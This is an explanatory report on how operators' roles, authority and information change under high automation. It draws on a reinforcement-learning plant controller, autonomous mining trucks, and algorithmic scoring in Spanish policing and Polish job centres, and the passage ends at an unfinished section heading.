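# Operators who supply data and supervise: authority, information and consistent performance under high automation

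## How an operator's job changes when the system decides

In many workplaces, computers now make decisions that people used to make. The operator, a person who works with an automated system while it runs, usually stays on with different duties. Some operators become data providers, who mainly supply the system with information such as readings, form entries or responses to its prompts. Others become supervisors, who do not manage staff but watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. Many jobs combine the two roles. The change affects control rooms, vehicles, clinics, warehouses and public offices, though most of the research comes from process plants and aviation.

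The job changed in this way at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a distillation column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons. Operators used to adjust two valves about every fifteen minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's 2026 conference report, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The plant's existing control software had never managed those valves. In *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story from Yokogawa, which supplied the new controller, plant staff recall a heavy workload and frequent interventions whenever something disturbed the process.

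Engineers used a simulator of the column to train a reinforcement-learning model, which is software that improves by trial and error against a score. For six months, operators reviewed the settings the model recommended and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. Then, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model moved the valves itself for 840 hours, and nobody took over. The two companies announced formal adoption a year later, in Yokogawa (2023), and by 2026 the model had run for more than four years. The operators now watch the model and can stop it, and the older alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions) stay active.

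All of this comes from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage, so the performance figures warrant some caution. It is easier to accept that the same crew went from choosing valve positions to checking and copying a machine's choices, and then to watching.

### Why organisations hand over the decision

ENEOS Materials reports that the column uses about 40% less steam than under manual control. Staff also say that the model can work both valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. Yokogawa (2022) relays comments from the field that the burden on operators fell. These are good reasons to let the system decide, and similar ones appear elsewhere.

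*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, argues that threats now approach too fast for crews to manage an engagement without automatic data processing. It lists three general reasons for automating: people cannot do the task, they do it badly or only under heavy workload, or they could use help with a side task, as a driver uses cruise control.

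In offices, the usual argument for automation is cost. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) cite company reports of 50% cost savings and 3,000 working hours saved a month from software that performs routine clerical steps. The companies were describing their own projects, but even a fraction of such savings would justify a serious look. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) names safety and efficiency, which includes cost and staffing, as the main pressures to automate in its field. It rejects the common motive of using technology simply because it exists.

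The remaining attraction of automated decisions is uniformity. A computer can apply one rule to every shift and every applicant, and it does not skip steps because of fatigue on a night shift. Even Oil & Gas IQ's *The Fragility Trap*, a trade commentary that warns that operators can become mere executors of system output, counts standardisation among the most effective tools for safety, quality and consistency.

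### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This is the usual way to describe which parts of the work have moved from the operator to the machine. In a hospital, a monitor might flag abnormal symptoms, one program might combine them into a diagnosis, another might recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump might deliver it. The hospital can automate any one of these stages and leave the next to a physician.

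Operators supply data in the first stage, when they read a gauge, fill in a form or answer a prompt, and the system does the rest. They supervise after the third stage, when they watch the system's choice take effect and may stop it. At Yokkaichi, instruments already supplied the process data. During the six-month trial, the model analysed the data and proposed settings, while the operators kept the final say on each setting and carried out the fourth stage by hand. After the trial, the model also made the final decisions and carried them out.

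Operators in process plants are probably supplying less data than they used to. David Strobhar, a human-factors consultant, observes in Chemical Processing's *Tasks to Activities* that sensors can now detect the vibration, leaks and valve positions that field operators used to check in person, so the old description of them as the control room's "eyes and ears" is losing its meaning. In offices and clinics, someone still has to enter the data, because no sensor records a family's circumstances or a patient's account of pain. That operator often has private information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks. If the form has no field for this information, the later stages run without it.

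Errors at one stage also affect later stages. In both Gulf wars, Patriot missile batteries successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored. Hawley and colleagues also report that the batteries engaged friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, which they attribute to misclassified radar tracks. Classification is part of the analysis stage, so an operator who watches only the last stage sees a correct response to a wrong identification.

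Vu and colleagues apply the same four stages to business processes, where a dashboard presents information and a decision-support tool recommends an action. They are cautious about applying the rest of the research, most of which concerns sensory and motor tasks, often in emergencies. A claims office rarely has to act within seconds to prevent an accident. The vocabulary transfers well enough, but findings about reaction and recovery need fresh evidence in each setting.

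### Levels, from advice to action without a veto

A system can do more or less of the work in the choosing stage. The National Research Council uses a ten-level scale that originated with the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The right-hand column below shows what each level means for the operator.

| Level | What the computer does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Make every decision |
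| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose, or look beyond the list |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Take it or do something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the operator objects | Veto before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Respond after the event |
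| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Ask, then respond |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its program calls for it | Respond to whatever it reports |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the operator | Nothing, as far as this decision goes |

If the operator is inattentive and does nothing, the work is held up at level 5, but at level 6 the system's decision goes ahead. From level 7 upwards, the operator has no veto. An operator overrides the system by replacing or cancelling a decision it has made or proposed, so a refusal at level 5 and a veto at level 6 are both overrides.

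During its trial the Yokkaichi model worked at level 4, since the operators typed in what they accepted. It now works at level 7 or above, depending on what the screens show. The stop control fits the scale poorly because it ends the model's control of the column entirely. That is a much bigger step than rejecting one valve movement, so an operator who dislikes a single movement may well hesitate to use it. Hawley and colleagues, following Sheridan, would call this trading control, where person and computer replace each other, rather than sharing control, where each handles a different part of the job at the same time.

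The National Research Council ties the appropriate level of automation to how uncertain a decision's results are. Handing an aircraft from one controller to another has predictable, low-risk results, so a computer can make that decision. The result of an instruction to a pilot is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly, so the Council would keep such decisions at the lower levels of automation.

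The degree of automation combines how many stages a system performs with how completely it performs them. A system that covers more stages at the same level has a higher degree of automation, but there is no way to say how much higher. The measure cannot rank a system that analyses everything against one that makes only modest suggestions about action.

Some researchers doubt that the scheme of stages and levels describes real work. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by David Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match observations. Designers still use the scheme. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) treat levels of automation as a shared language for designers planning teams in which control shifts between people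 and machines. This is a sensible use, because the stages and levels describe a job accurately enough to discuss it, but finding out how well operators will perform in that job requires testing them.

### Supervisory control and Bainbridge's argument

When the system decides and the operator watches, engineers call the operator's job supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as setting initial conditions for a computer, monitoring it, adjusting it occasionally and receiving information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. Closing the loop means measuring, acting and correcting without waiting for anyone. They conceded that engineers were then beginners at designing such systems.

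In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the operator's job is harder than it looks. She argued that designers see operators as unreliable and try to remove as much of their work as possible, leaving them only the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to supporting the person who does them.

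The operator is typically left to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails. Taking over requires practised manual skill and a working knowledge of the process, both of which fade without use. It also requires an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that understanding. A supervisor who must act at once has no time to do this, and needs more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong.

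Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then someone must notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes require a written log to keep the operator attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the organisation installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

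She concludes that automation, paradoxically, leaves the operator a task that only someone in continuous control could do. The most successful systems, which seldom need help, may therefore require the greatest investment in training.

The paper is a reasoned review with examples, mostly from process control and flight decks, and contains no new experiments. Bainbridge insisted on automatic protection against very fast failures, so she was not arguing against automation. To keep operators capable, she suggested a period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice. Later experiments tested parts of her argument by having people take over after a failure.

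Bainbridge expected the problem to build up during trouble-free running, so four good years at Yokkaichi do not refute her. The plant's fallback is to stop the model and return to conventional operation, which for these two valves meant adjustment by hand every fifteen minutes. The crew of 2022 knew how to do that, but operators who joined later may have had little practice. Bainbridge similarly worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators.

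### Control, authority, responsibility and information

Being in charge has at least four parts, though discussions of these jobs often treat it as one condition. Control is the physical or technical means to change what happens in the time available. Authority is the right to use those means. Responsibility is being answerable for the result, and information is what a person needs to know to judge the decision. An operator can lack any one of these while having the others.

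An operator cannot control a reactor fault that develops within seconds. The operator may see the alarm, have the authority to respond and be responsible for the outcome, but still be too slow. Bainbridge thought such faults required an automatic response, whatever the expense. If no reliable response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

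She also knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was there. They knew the process, ran the shift and could reach the switch, but they didn't have permission to use it.

An operator can lack information without realizing it. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault, keeping every reading near its target until the fault is beyond correction. The operator may then have the switch, the authority to use it and responsibility for the plant, but no sign that anything is wrong.

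Responsibility can be missing even when the other conditions are met. For example, a process engineer might be able and authorised to retune an optimiser, and see all the same trends as the control room. But if the incident form records only the operator on shift, nobody questions the engineer when a batch fails. The operator may then be in a responsibility-authority double bind, answerable for an outcome without the authority to control what produced it.

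Full decision authority is both the right and the practical ability to make, change or stop a decision. Formal authority is the right alone, as stated in rules, job descriptions and software permissions. Practical authority is what an operator can do given time, targets, penalties and the interface. The two can differ even in a well-run plant. During the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, operators who could stop the model called a colleague several times to ask whether they were allowed to, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of and they were nervous. They may have had the formal authority all along but not felt free to use it.

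### What consistent performance means

Organisations often automate to get more consistent performance. Performance consistency is how little results vary between operators, over time, and between ordinary and unusual conditions. A system can improve consistency in one of these respects and worsen it in another.

Before an AI model took over control, the butadiene column met its specification most of the time. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* describes occasional brief upsets and small inconsistencies that hindered production. The model now keeps the liquid level within about 5% of its target, and staff hope for 2%. It has kept working through seasonal temperature swings of around 40°C and daily changes in the feedstock. By the companies' account, results vary less over time, and differences between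 operators no longer affect them while the model runs. The 35-day run included no manual takeover, so it provides no evidence of how steady the column would be if the model stopped and operators had to resume control.

Decisions can also be consistent without being accurate. Ten benefits officers who each misjudge a few cases will misjudge different ones, and a colleague may notice. But if a rule is wrong for one type of case, every office that uses it will make the same mistake, and the results will look consistent.

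## Recording what operators do at each stage of a decision

Anyone redesigning a job like this, or judging whether it works, first needs to know what the operator does. A role map records this by listing each decision a system makes, with the people and machines that take part in it. An analyst can draw one up in three steps.

1. List the decisions the system makes or proposes, one to a line.
2. For each decision, write down who supplies the data, who analyses them, who chooses, who acts, who can stop the action and who learns the result. An entry may name a person or a piece of software.
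3. Fill in the map from job descriptions, procedures and software permissions. Fill it in again from what people do on observed shifts, and compare the two versions.

The questions about supplying, analysing, choosing and acting follow the four stages of a task. These stages do not cover stopping the action or learning the result. Both matter because an operator who cannot stop a decision is only an onlooker, and one who supplies data but never learns the result cannot find out that the data were wrong.

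Splitting decisions finely helps. Stopping a truck and restarting it belong on separate lines, because different people may handle them. The entry for who can stop a decision should also include how they can stop it. A worker who has to radio a colleague and ask for a stop has less power to stop the truck than the colleague with the button.

People often supply data without typing anything. Many underground mines estimate the iron content of ore from the weight of each loader bucket, and use the estimate to help decide which sections to extract. According to Luleå University of Technology's *Automation is changing more than just mining machines* (2026), the doctoral researcher Muhammad Tariq found that the size of the broken rock, the fill of the bucket and the type of machine also affect the result. A loader operator who leaves a bucket partly empty therefore changes the data used in a decision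 about ore quality. A role map should record this effect, which a job description is unlikely to mention.

Combining several methods is the best way to record the observed version. In a study of remote-controlled machines in a working underground mine, Man and colleagues interviewed operators for about an hour each as the operators ran the machines, watched their daily routine and held a workshop with seven employees, including operators and business managers. Operators can point to a step as they perform it, which is easier than remembering it later. A mixed workshop lets managers and operators correct each other.

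### What the trucks and the fleet software decide

Driverless haul trucks are a good worked example because several people share what used to be one driver's job, and because the trucks are common. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, a University of Queensland white paper, put the world total at 1,070 trucks in 2022. More recently, AusIMM, the Australasian mining institute, reported that a single supplier, EACON, had deployed 1,500 trucks in two and a half years. Rio Tinto's truck fleet in Western Australia's Pilbara region is now more than 90% autonomous, according to the trade magazine MINE.

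Komatsu's *Beyond Automation* (2025) describes the sequence of decisions at Boliden's Aitik copper mine in northern Sweden, which uses Komatsu's system. Mine planners set production targets and equipment locations. Fleet-management software processes the mine layout and those targets, then sends the requirements to a supervisory system, which gives each truck its assignment. The truck then steers, brakes and keeps to its lane by itself, and also brakes if something enters its path.

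Several people still help run the driverless trucks. A central controller sets speed restrictions and dumping courses, watches road conditions and steps in when a truck breaks down. A pit patroller works on the ground, finds out why a truck has stopped, removes the obstacle and restarts the truck or asks the control room to do it. Many Australian control rooms also have a "builder", who maintains the digital map of the mine and takes some of the radio calls. Water carts, graders and light vehicles still have drivers and share the roads with the trucks. A screen in the cab shows these drivers each truck's permission line, which is the stretch of path the truck is about to use.

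The table fills in the map for three decisions. It combines Komatsu's description with Australian accounts of control-room work and incidents, so an actual mine would need to check every entry.

| | Rerouting a truck | Stopping for an obstacle | Updating the mine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies data | Planners, the trucks' position signals, pit staff who report road conditions | The truck's sensors, position signals from staffed vehicles | Survey and pit staff, the builder |
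| Who analyses | Fleet software | The truck's onboard system | The builder |
| Who chooses | Fleet software, within limits the controller sets | The truck's onboard system | The builder or controller, who releases the new road |
| Who acts | The truck | The truck | The supervisory system, which sends trucks along the road |
| Who can stop it | The controller | Nobody in the time available | The controller; pit staff can only call the control room |
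| Who learns the result | The controller, and nearby drivers who read their screens | The controller, and the patroller who goes to look | The trucks at once; drivers only if someone tells them or marks the road |

The mine map column has the most human entries. It looks the least urgent, but an error in the map can put a truck where nobody expects it. In August 2014 an autonomous truck turned across the path of a water cart and they collided. Someone had released a turning loop for the truck in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told people in the pit what it was for. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe this case and a 2018 incident in which an incorrect boundary let an autonomous drill cross into an area where people were working. Workers saw the drill coming but had no way to stop it themselves, so they called the control room to tell the controller.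 It stopped about 15 metres from a staffed drill.

The record also needs a separate line for restarting a truck. In December 2019 two workers went to move a pair of trucks that had lost communication. The trucks were in "exception" mode, with their brakes on, but had not been fully suspended. When the light vehicles nearby were switched off, the safety zones around those vehicles disappeared from the system and the trucks resumed work. One worker was climbing into a cab at the time, and the other had to step out of the way. Whoever switched off the light vehicles had in effect restarted the trucks, probably without knowing it.

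Controllers also take over the assignments that the software fails to complete. At one site, they had to check the signal light at the tipping point and then tip these loads by remote command, but trucks still tipped when the light was red. An analyst who recorded tipping on the map as the truck's task would miss the controller's decision and the check it depends on.

### More tasks, or the same tasks more often

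Researchers disagree about whether automation gives operators more varied work. *Autonomy for whom?*, an exploratory case study by researchers in Luleå, Sweden, found that autonomous haulage at an open-pit mine made operators' work more varied, and also more standardised and bound by procedure. Erik Lund's doctoral thesis, summarised in Luleå University of Technology's *Humans remain crucial in industrial automation* (2026), describes a similar move from driving machines to monitoring and intervening across a whole system. Lund's *What happens to work when mining technology becomes autonomous?* outlines a qualitative study of one such changeover in northern Sweden. These accounts probably overlap, so they are best treated as one case.

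For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, Chirgwin (2021) observed seven control rooms at four Australian coal and iron-ore companies over six years and informally interviewed more than 100 people, including mine staff, suppliers and educators. Many of a controller's tasks were the same with driverless trucks as with staffed ones, but their frequency changed. Controllers of driverless trucks had to take some actions every few minutes, and several at once.

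*Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, the loader study by Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas, found that operators also described their tasks as almost the same as before. They still reported tonnages, buckets and equipment status by radio. The researchers interviewed ten people at an underground mine, five of them control-room operators, and observed the work for three days.

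Knowing each person's previous job makes the findings easier to reconcile. A truck driver who becomes a central controller gains many tasks, while a dispatcher who already directed forty drivers by radio keeps familiar tasks and does them faster. A role map should therefore record the old job as well as the new one, at least for staff who have changed roles.

*Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, a small factory study of ten operators who worked beside a collaborative robot, suggests that a robot can affect different kinds of autonomy differently. The operators' scores showed no change in task variety. Most had less say over when and how they worked, because they often had to wait for the robot, but felt they had more say in decisions, because they could change the pace and the division of tasks. A general question about "autonomy" would have blurred these two effects, which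 is a good reason to ask about one decision at a time.

### How much work reaches the controller

Chirgwin combined responsibility charts from all seven control rooms into one matrix that shows who is responsible for each task, who is accountable, whom to consult and whom to inform. The controller had some part in 122 of the 232 tasks and direct responsibility for 52. No other role was responsible for more than 17.

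The matrix counts tasks but not how long they take, so it cannot prove that controllers had three times as much work as anyone else. Her observations add some evidence about their workload. Controllers commonly went up to six hours without a break, often because nobody could replace them. Several who had run both kinds of fleet had expected automation to make the job easier, but found that it increased their workload and the communication they handled. All the controllers she interviewed also had to write manual shift reports, although the fleet system could already record much of what happened.

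Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reach the same conclusion about workload, but they quote Chirgwin at length, so their agreement adds little evidence. They also include an interview by the researcher Todd Pascoe, in which a controller says that forty truck drivers used to think for themselves, whereas one controller now looks after about 25 trucks on average, with one builder to help. In *The Future of Skills in Mining Automation Control Rooms*, Chirgwin (2022) studied a room where ten controllers ran 100 trucks, and again listed high mental workload, multitasking and the strain of sustained attention among the main problems.

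The loader operators disagreed about workload. One found it similar to that of manual operation, while another found it higher in the control room because it was hard to concentrate after long periods of watching. A third pointed out that conditions underground had made manual work stressful too. Some of these operators ran one loader and others up to three, which may explain part of the difference. The haulage findings are not a reliable guide to operators who watch a single machine, whose difficulty may be having too little to do.

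Each line of a role map also needs to show how often the decision comes up in a shift and how many other decisions are usually waiting at the same time. Without these numbers, a controller with fifty manageable tasks looks the same on the map as one whose fifty tasks arrive together.

### Isolation and handovers

*Autonomy for whom?* found less social interaction and a risk of isolation after the changeover. The loader operators said much the same. They worked a different shift from the underground crew and spoke mostly to supervisors, dispatchers and technicians. Some had become disengaged from their weekly pre-start meeting. In Chirgwin's busier control rooms, people sat near their colleagues but rarely had time to talk.

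The loss of company matters in itself, and it can also cut off information. Loaders still need fuel, and someone underground has to clean dust off their cameras and lasers. A worker who goes to retrieve a loader has to know what the control-room operator was doing in the area, then put up barriers and secure the passages. If the two have never met, they depend entirely on a radio call to exchange this information. A role map should show this exchange as data supplied in both directions.

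Information can also be lost at handovers. Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues found that operators did not hand over consistently, even though they all had the information needed to understand the state of the system and its likely hazards. The researchers also noted that the mine allowed little time for handovers. Chirgwin often saw controllers at on-site rooms arrive before the production crews and stay late, much as Bainbridge's manual operators came in early. If a good handover happens only because people give up their own time, that time will not appear in the job description, and the practice may end when the staff change.

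Evidence on isolation comes from only a few mines, and the loader study covered five operators. The need for a proper handover should also apply in hospitals and process plants, which run around the clock too. Many offices have no shift changes, but when one clerk passes a case to another, there is the same question of what the second clerk is told.

### Cues that disappear when the operator leaves the machine

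A driver in the cab can hear the engine labour and feel the tyres slip or the cab shake, and slows down without having to look anything up. When a mine moves the operator to a control room, the operator loses this data unless someone replaces it. It is easy to leave off a role map because nobody ever had the task of supplying it.

At the underground mine, operators of the automated loaders had camera views, machine readings and visual alarms such as traffic-light indicators. They had no audible alarms and could no longer hear the loader or feel it vibrate. One operator said it had become difficult to keep the tyres from slipping because the road was hard to see on the screen. The mine added a rear camera to the loader to improve visibility.

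The controller of a truck fleet has a similar gap. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that control-room staff cannot observe road conditions directly, so they rely on people in the mine to report a wet ramp before they can slow the trucks. The white paper reviews 53 incidents with autonomous haul trucks that Western Australia's mining regulator summarised between January 2010 and May 2021. Ten involved a loss of traction on wet roads. In one, a truck sliding down an overwatered ramp stopped nine seconds after its wheels lost grip, too soon for a controller to do much. To be useful, a speed restriction had to come earlier, and that depended on someone reporting the water.

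These summaries can show how incidents happen, but not how often, because they do not count the trips that went well. On the available figures, driverless trucks have made mines safer overall. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90% over four years spanning the introduction of driverless trucks. The lost cues are therefore a poor argument for putting drivers back in the cab, but they are a reason to improve the control room and the reporting from the pit.

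Not every lost cue needs replacing. The white paper describes an earlier Australian project that tested combinations of picture, sound and motion for people driving bulldozers by remote control. Picture quality affected performance most, and adding motion brought no further benefit. That result is for bulk pushing at surface coal mines and may not hold for a loader on an underground road. Still, it suggests that drivers saying they miss the vibration is not enough reason to fit a moving seat. It makes more sense to identify which decision the cue used to support, then test whether operators make that decision less well without it.

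People who remotely assist driverless cars also lose direct contact with the road. Office workers can lose cues equivalent to engine noise. For example, a clerk who receives completed forms instead of interviewing applicants can no longer hear hesitation or confusion. Studies of mining machines cannot show whether this changes the clerk's decisions, so it would have to be tested in offices.

### How a role map goes wrong

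In mining, copying the job description into a role map would produce very little. Chirgwin found unclear role descriptions in all seven control rooms. For her 2022 paper, she turned to recruitment advertisements to learn what a controller does, but they listed computer literacy, communication skills and an ability to work under pressure, none of which is a decision. Even a clear description gives only the intended job, so the procedure calls for a second version based on observation.

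Written rules can mislead in the same way. In 2019 a semi-autonomous bulldozer hit an excavator at a mine in New South Wales. Under a written procedure, staffed machines were not supposed to enter a strip where a bulldozer was working. But an excavator had to clear material from the area the bulldozers reversed into, and its operator had worked his way to the back of an active strip. Anyone who followed the excavator for a shift would have seen the two machines converge, which a map made from the procedure would not have shown.

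Informal workarounds are harder to find because they often work. Chirgwin argues that people frequently hide inefficiencies by overriding poor decisions that result from bad data or a badly configured system. Production continues, and the software appears to have worked without help. Her matrix also leaves out some informal work. She removed tasks that had little to do with running the fleet so that she could average across sites, although she had seen controllers overloaded with them. This was reasonable for comparing roles, but an employer who wanted to know whether one controller could cope would have to include those tasks.

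Observation may not catch this either. The control rooms looked orderly to Chirgwin until she took a controller's job for five months at one site. Her employment at the rooms she observed may have biased her judgement, but an outsider would probably have missed much of what she saw. Most analysts cannot spend five months in the job, but they can ask operators what they did the last time the system made an error and compare the answers with system records. Recordings showed one light vehicle driving through an intersection less than 10 metres from a turning haul truck. The light vehicle's driver had not reported the event. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, a habit that an interview about normal procedure would not have revealed.

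A map can also be accurate but cover only normal operation. During the loader study, the Wi-Fi dropped out frequently, and on those days operators could not work consistently. In October 2018, a worker went to recover an autonomous truck that had stopped on a ramp and drove it manually into the path of another truck. The recovered truck had not yet begun to broadcast its position, and nothing in the cab indicated this to the driver. The truck normally has no driver, so a map of normal operation would leave this worker out.

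The map should also have lines for disruptions such as a lost connection, a breakdown, a software update, a manual recovery, or a shift with too few staff. If none of these happens during the observed shifts, the analyst can walk through a past incident with the people who handled it, or run a drill. Likewise, in a clinic or benefits office, someone still has to decide who gets treated or paid when the system is down, and the map should name that person and list the information they will have.

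## Finding out who can change a decision

A role map can wrongly name an operator as the person who stops a decision. The software may block the change, a manager may have to approve it, or the operator may expect trouble for making it. These obstacles matter most when the operator will be held accountable for the result.

### Responsible without the authority to act

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) illustrates the responsibility-authority double bind with a nuclear power plant that Hirschhorn studied.

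After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to write detailed work procedures. Managers at this plant then told staff to follow every procedure word for word. But the procedures had gaps, some contradicted each other, and staff met situations nobody had foreseen. Staff were responsible for the poor result if they followed an inadequate procedure, and if they departed from it, they had broken the rule and also had to answer for anything that went wrong. They could ask for a change, but the process was slow, and waiting every time would have held up the work. Licensed staff also risked personal fines for errors.

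The workers coped by developing what Hirschhorn called a covert work system, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". An auditor who read the procedures and interviewed only managers would probably have concluded that everyone complied.

Decision software can put people in the same position. Woods and colleagues discuss expert systems, an older kind of program that asks a practitioner questions and produces a diagnosis. The practitioner supplies the data and remains responsible for the outcome, but the program controls how the problem is solved. Even if the output is called "advice", other people can use hindsight to blame the practitioner for rejecting it when it was right or following it when it was wrong. They can also blame a practitioner who correctly distrusted the advice but failed to solve the problem alone.

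Woods and colleagues call the research on splitting responsibility from authority limited but consistent. In the few studies they cite, operations that split the two coped poorly with surprises that their planned routines didn't cover. That is enough reason to look for the double bind in a clinic or a benefits office, but showing that it exists in a particular workplace takes evidence from that workplace.

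### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Researchers drawing on HAVEit, a European project on highly automated vehicles, extended this idea to four concepts: ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability means having the skill and resources, including time, to see what is happening, choose a response and carry it out, so it also covers the information an operator needs. Control here means influencing events, not just having the means to do so.

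The researchers argue that the four must fit together. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Suppose a mine controller is allowed to stop a truck but never has enough time to do it. The controller's authority exceeds their ability, and more training would not help. The mine needs either earlier warnings or an automatic stop. A shift supervisor who answers for a batch but cannot change its recipe has more responsibility than authority. Training would not help here either, so the plant should let the supervisor change the recipe or stop holding them responsible for the batch.

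The researchers draw diagrams that divide control between driver and car in percentages. These percentages are comparisons rather than calculations, and the researchers acknowledge that people can seldom divide responsibility so precisely in advance.

They also separate the authority to control something from the authority to change who controls it. In normal driving, the HAVEit car could suggest a different level of automation, but only the driver could switch to it. In an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, the car could take over by itself. The driver could still override it, even though the driver's ability had fallen sharply. The designers knew this broke their own rule but accepted it because the law required drivers to be able to override such interventions. An audit will often find such mismatches, and it should establish whether anyone chose them deliberately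 and who bears the consequences.

### First pass: what the rules and the software allow

The first pass of an authority audit covers formal authority. For each decision on the role map, the auditor collects the procedure, the job description and the software permissions, and answers these questions:

- Can the operator change the result itself, or only the data that go into it?
- In which directions can the operator change it, by how much, and until when?
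- Does the change take effect immediately, or does someone else have to sign it? What happens if that person refuses or doesn't reply?
- What follows automatically from the result, and can the operator change that too?
- Who can reverse the operator's change, and does the operator find out?

The auditor should then try the change in a test copy of the system, using an ordinary operator's login, because a manual may describe a button that only administrators can press. The auditor should also ask operators what they believe they are allowed to do, since even the Yokkaichi crew had doubts about using their stop control.

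#### VioGén: a score that officers can only raise

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The current software, VioGén-2, dates from October 2024 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). Spain's state secretariat for security set out the rules for using it in *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), which took effect at the end of June 2025.

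An officer gathers information from the victim, the alleged attacker, witnesses and documents, then fills in a risk form, which the victim never fills in herself. The officer answers "yes", "no" or "not known" for each indicator, and the software assigns a risk level of low, medium, high or extreme. Each level has protective measures that the police must apply, and officers may add others. If they can't arrange all the compulsory measures, they must tell whoever controls the resources and record the problem in the system.

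At the end of an assessment, the instruction allows officers to raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover and think the victim needs more protection. It gives them no power to lower the level, either then or when they reassess the case later. The instruction also states in general terms that the officer takes the final decision, whether or not the officer agrees with the system. An auditor who read only that statement would wrongly record that officers have full authority.

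Officers can affect the score through their answers. They may complete the first form as many times as necessary before the file goes to court, within a 72-hour limit, and the instruction encourages them to replace "not known" answers with facts. Later assessments can also lower the risk level. After the first reassessment, they are due within 72 hours for extreme risk, seven days for high risk and thirty days for medium risk. An officer who thinks a score is too high must therefore apply the measures and wait for a later assessment, or find information that changes an answer. The officer may also be tempted to change an answer without new information. If the system keeps earlier versions of the form, an auditor can look for answers that changed after the score appeared and ask what the officer had learned before changing them.

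The one-way rule is reasonable because underestimating the danger can lead to a woman's death, while overestimating it mainly wastes police time. That waste still matters, because officers who guard one woman unnecessarily have less time for others. Under the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, a police force could not fairly blame an officer for spending time on a case that the officer had no power to downgrade. It could ask why an officer did not raise a score, provided that the officer had the information and time to see the need.

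#### Polish job centres: no place for what the clerk knew

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted every unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help the person could apply for. About 2% were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the scoring system, describes how frontline staff interviewed each person at a computer. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that researches the internet and society, the program added up the answers and an algorithm chose the profile.

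The questions had fixed answers, such as a list of 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work. Someone's real obstacle might be a combination of two, or something that wasn't on the list. The clerk might learn this during the interview and have nowhere to enter it. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category afterwards.

The Polish clerks could therefore use less of their own knowledge than the Spanish police can. A Spanish officer who notices a danger missing from the form can raise the risk level because of it. Fixed answers limited what the clerks could contribute, and the rules then made the result hard to correct.

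Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, argue that profiling excluded many of the people clerks interviewed from employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be assigned the third profile, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help. Many unemployed people nevertheless challenged their results through administrative law.

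Job centres were also dissatisfied with the system. In the government's evaluation, 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. These answers do not show how often the profiles were wrong or how often clerks tried to change them. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use. The government later decided to scrap the system.

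An auditor of a similar system should ask clerks for recent cases in which none of the available answers fitted, and follow each one to its result. Adding a free-text box would help only if the text affects the score or someone with authority to change the decision reads it.

### Second pass: what happens when someone disagrees

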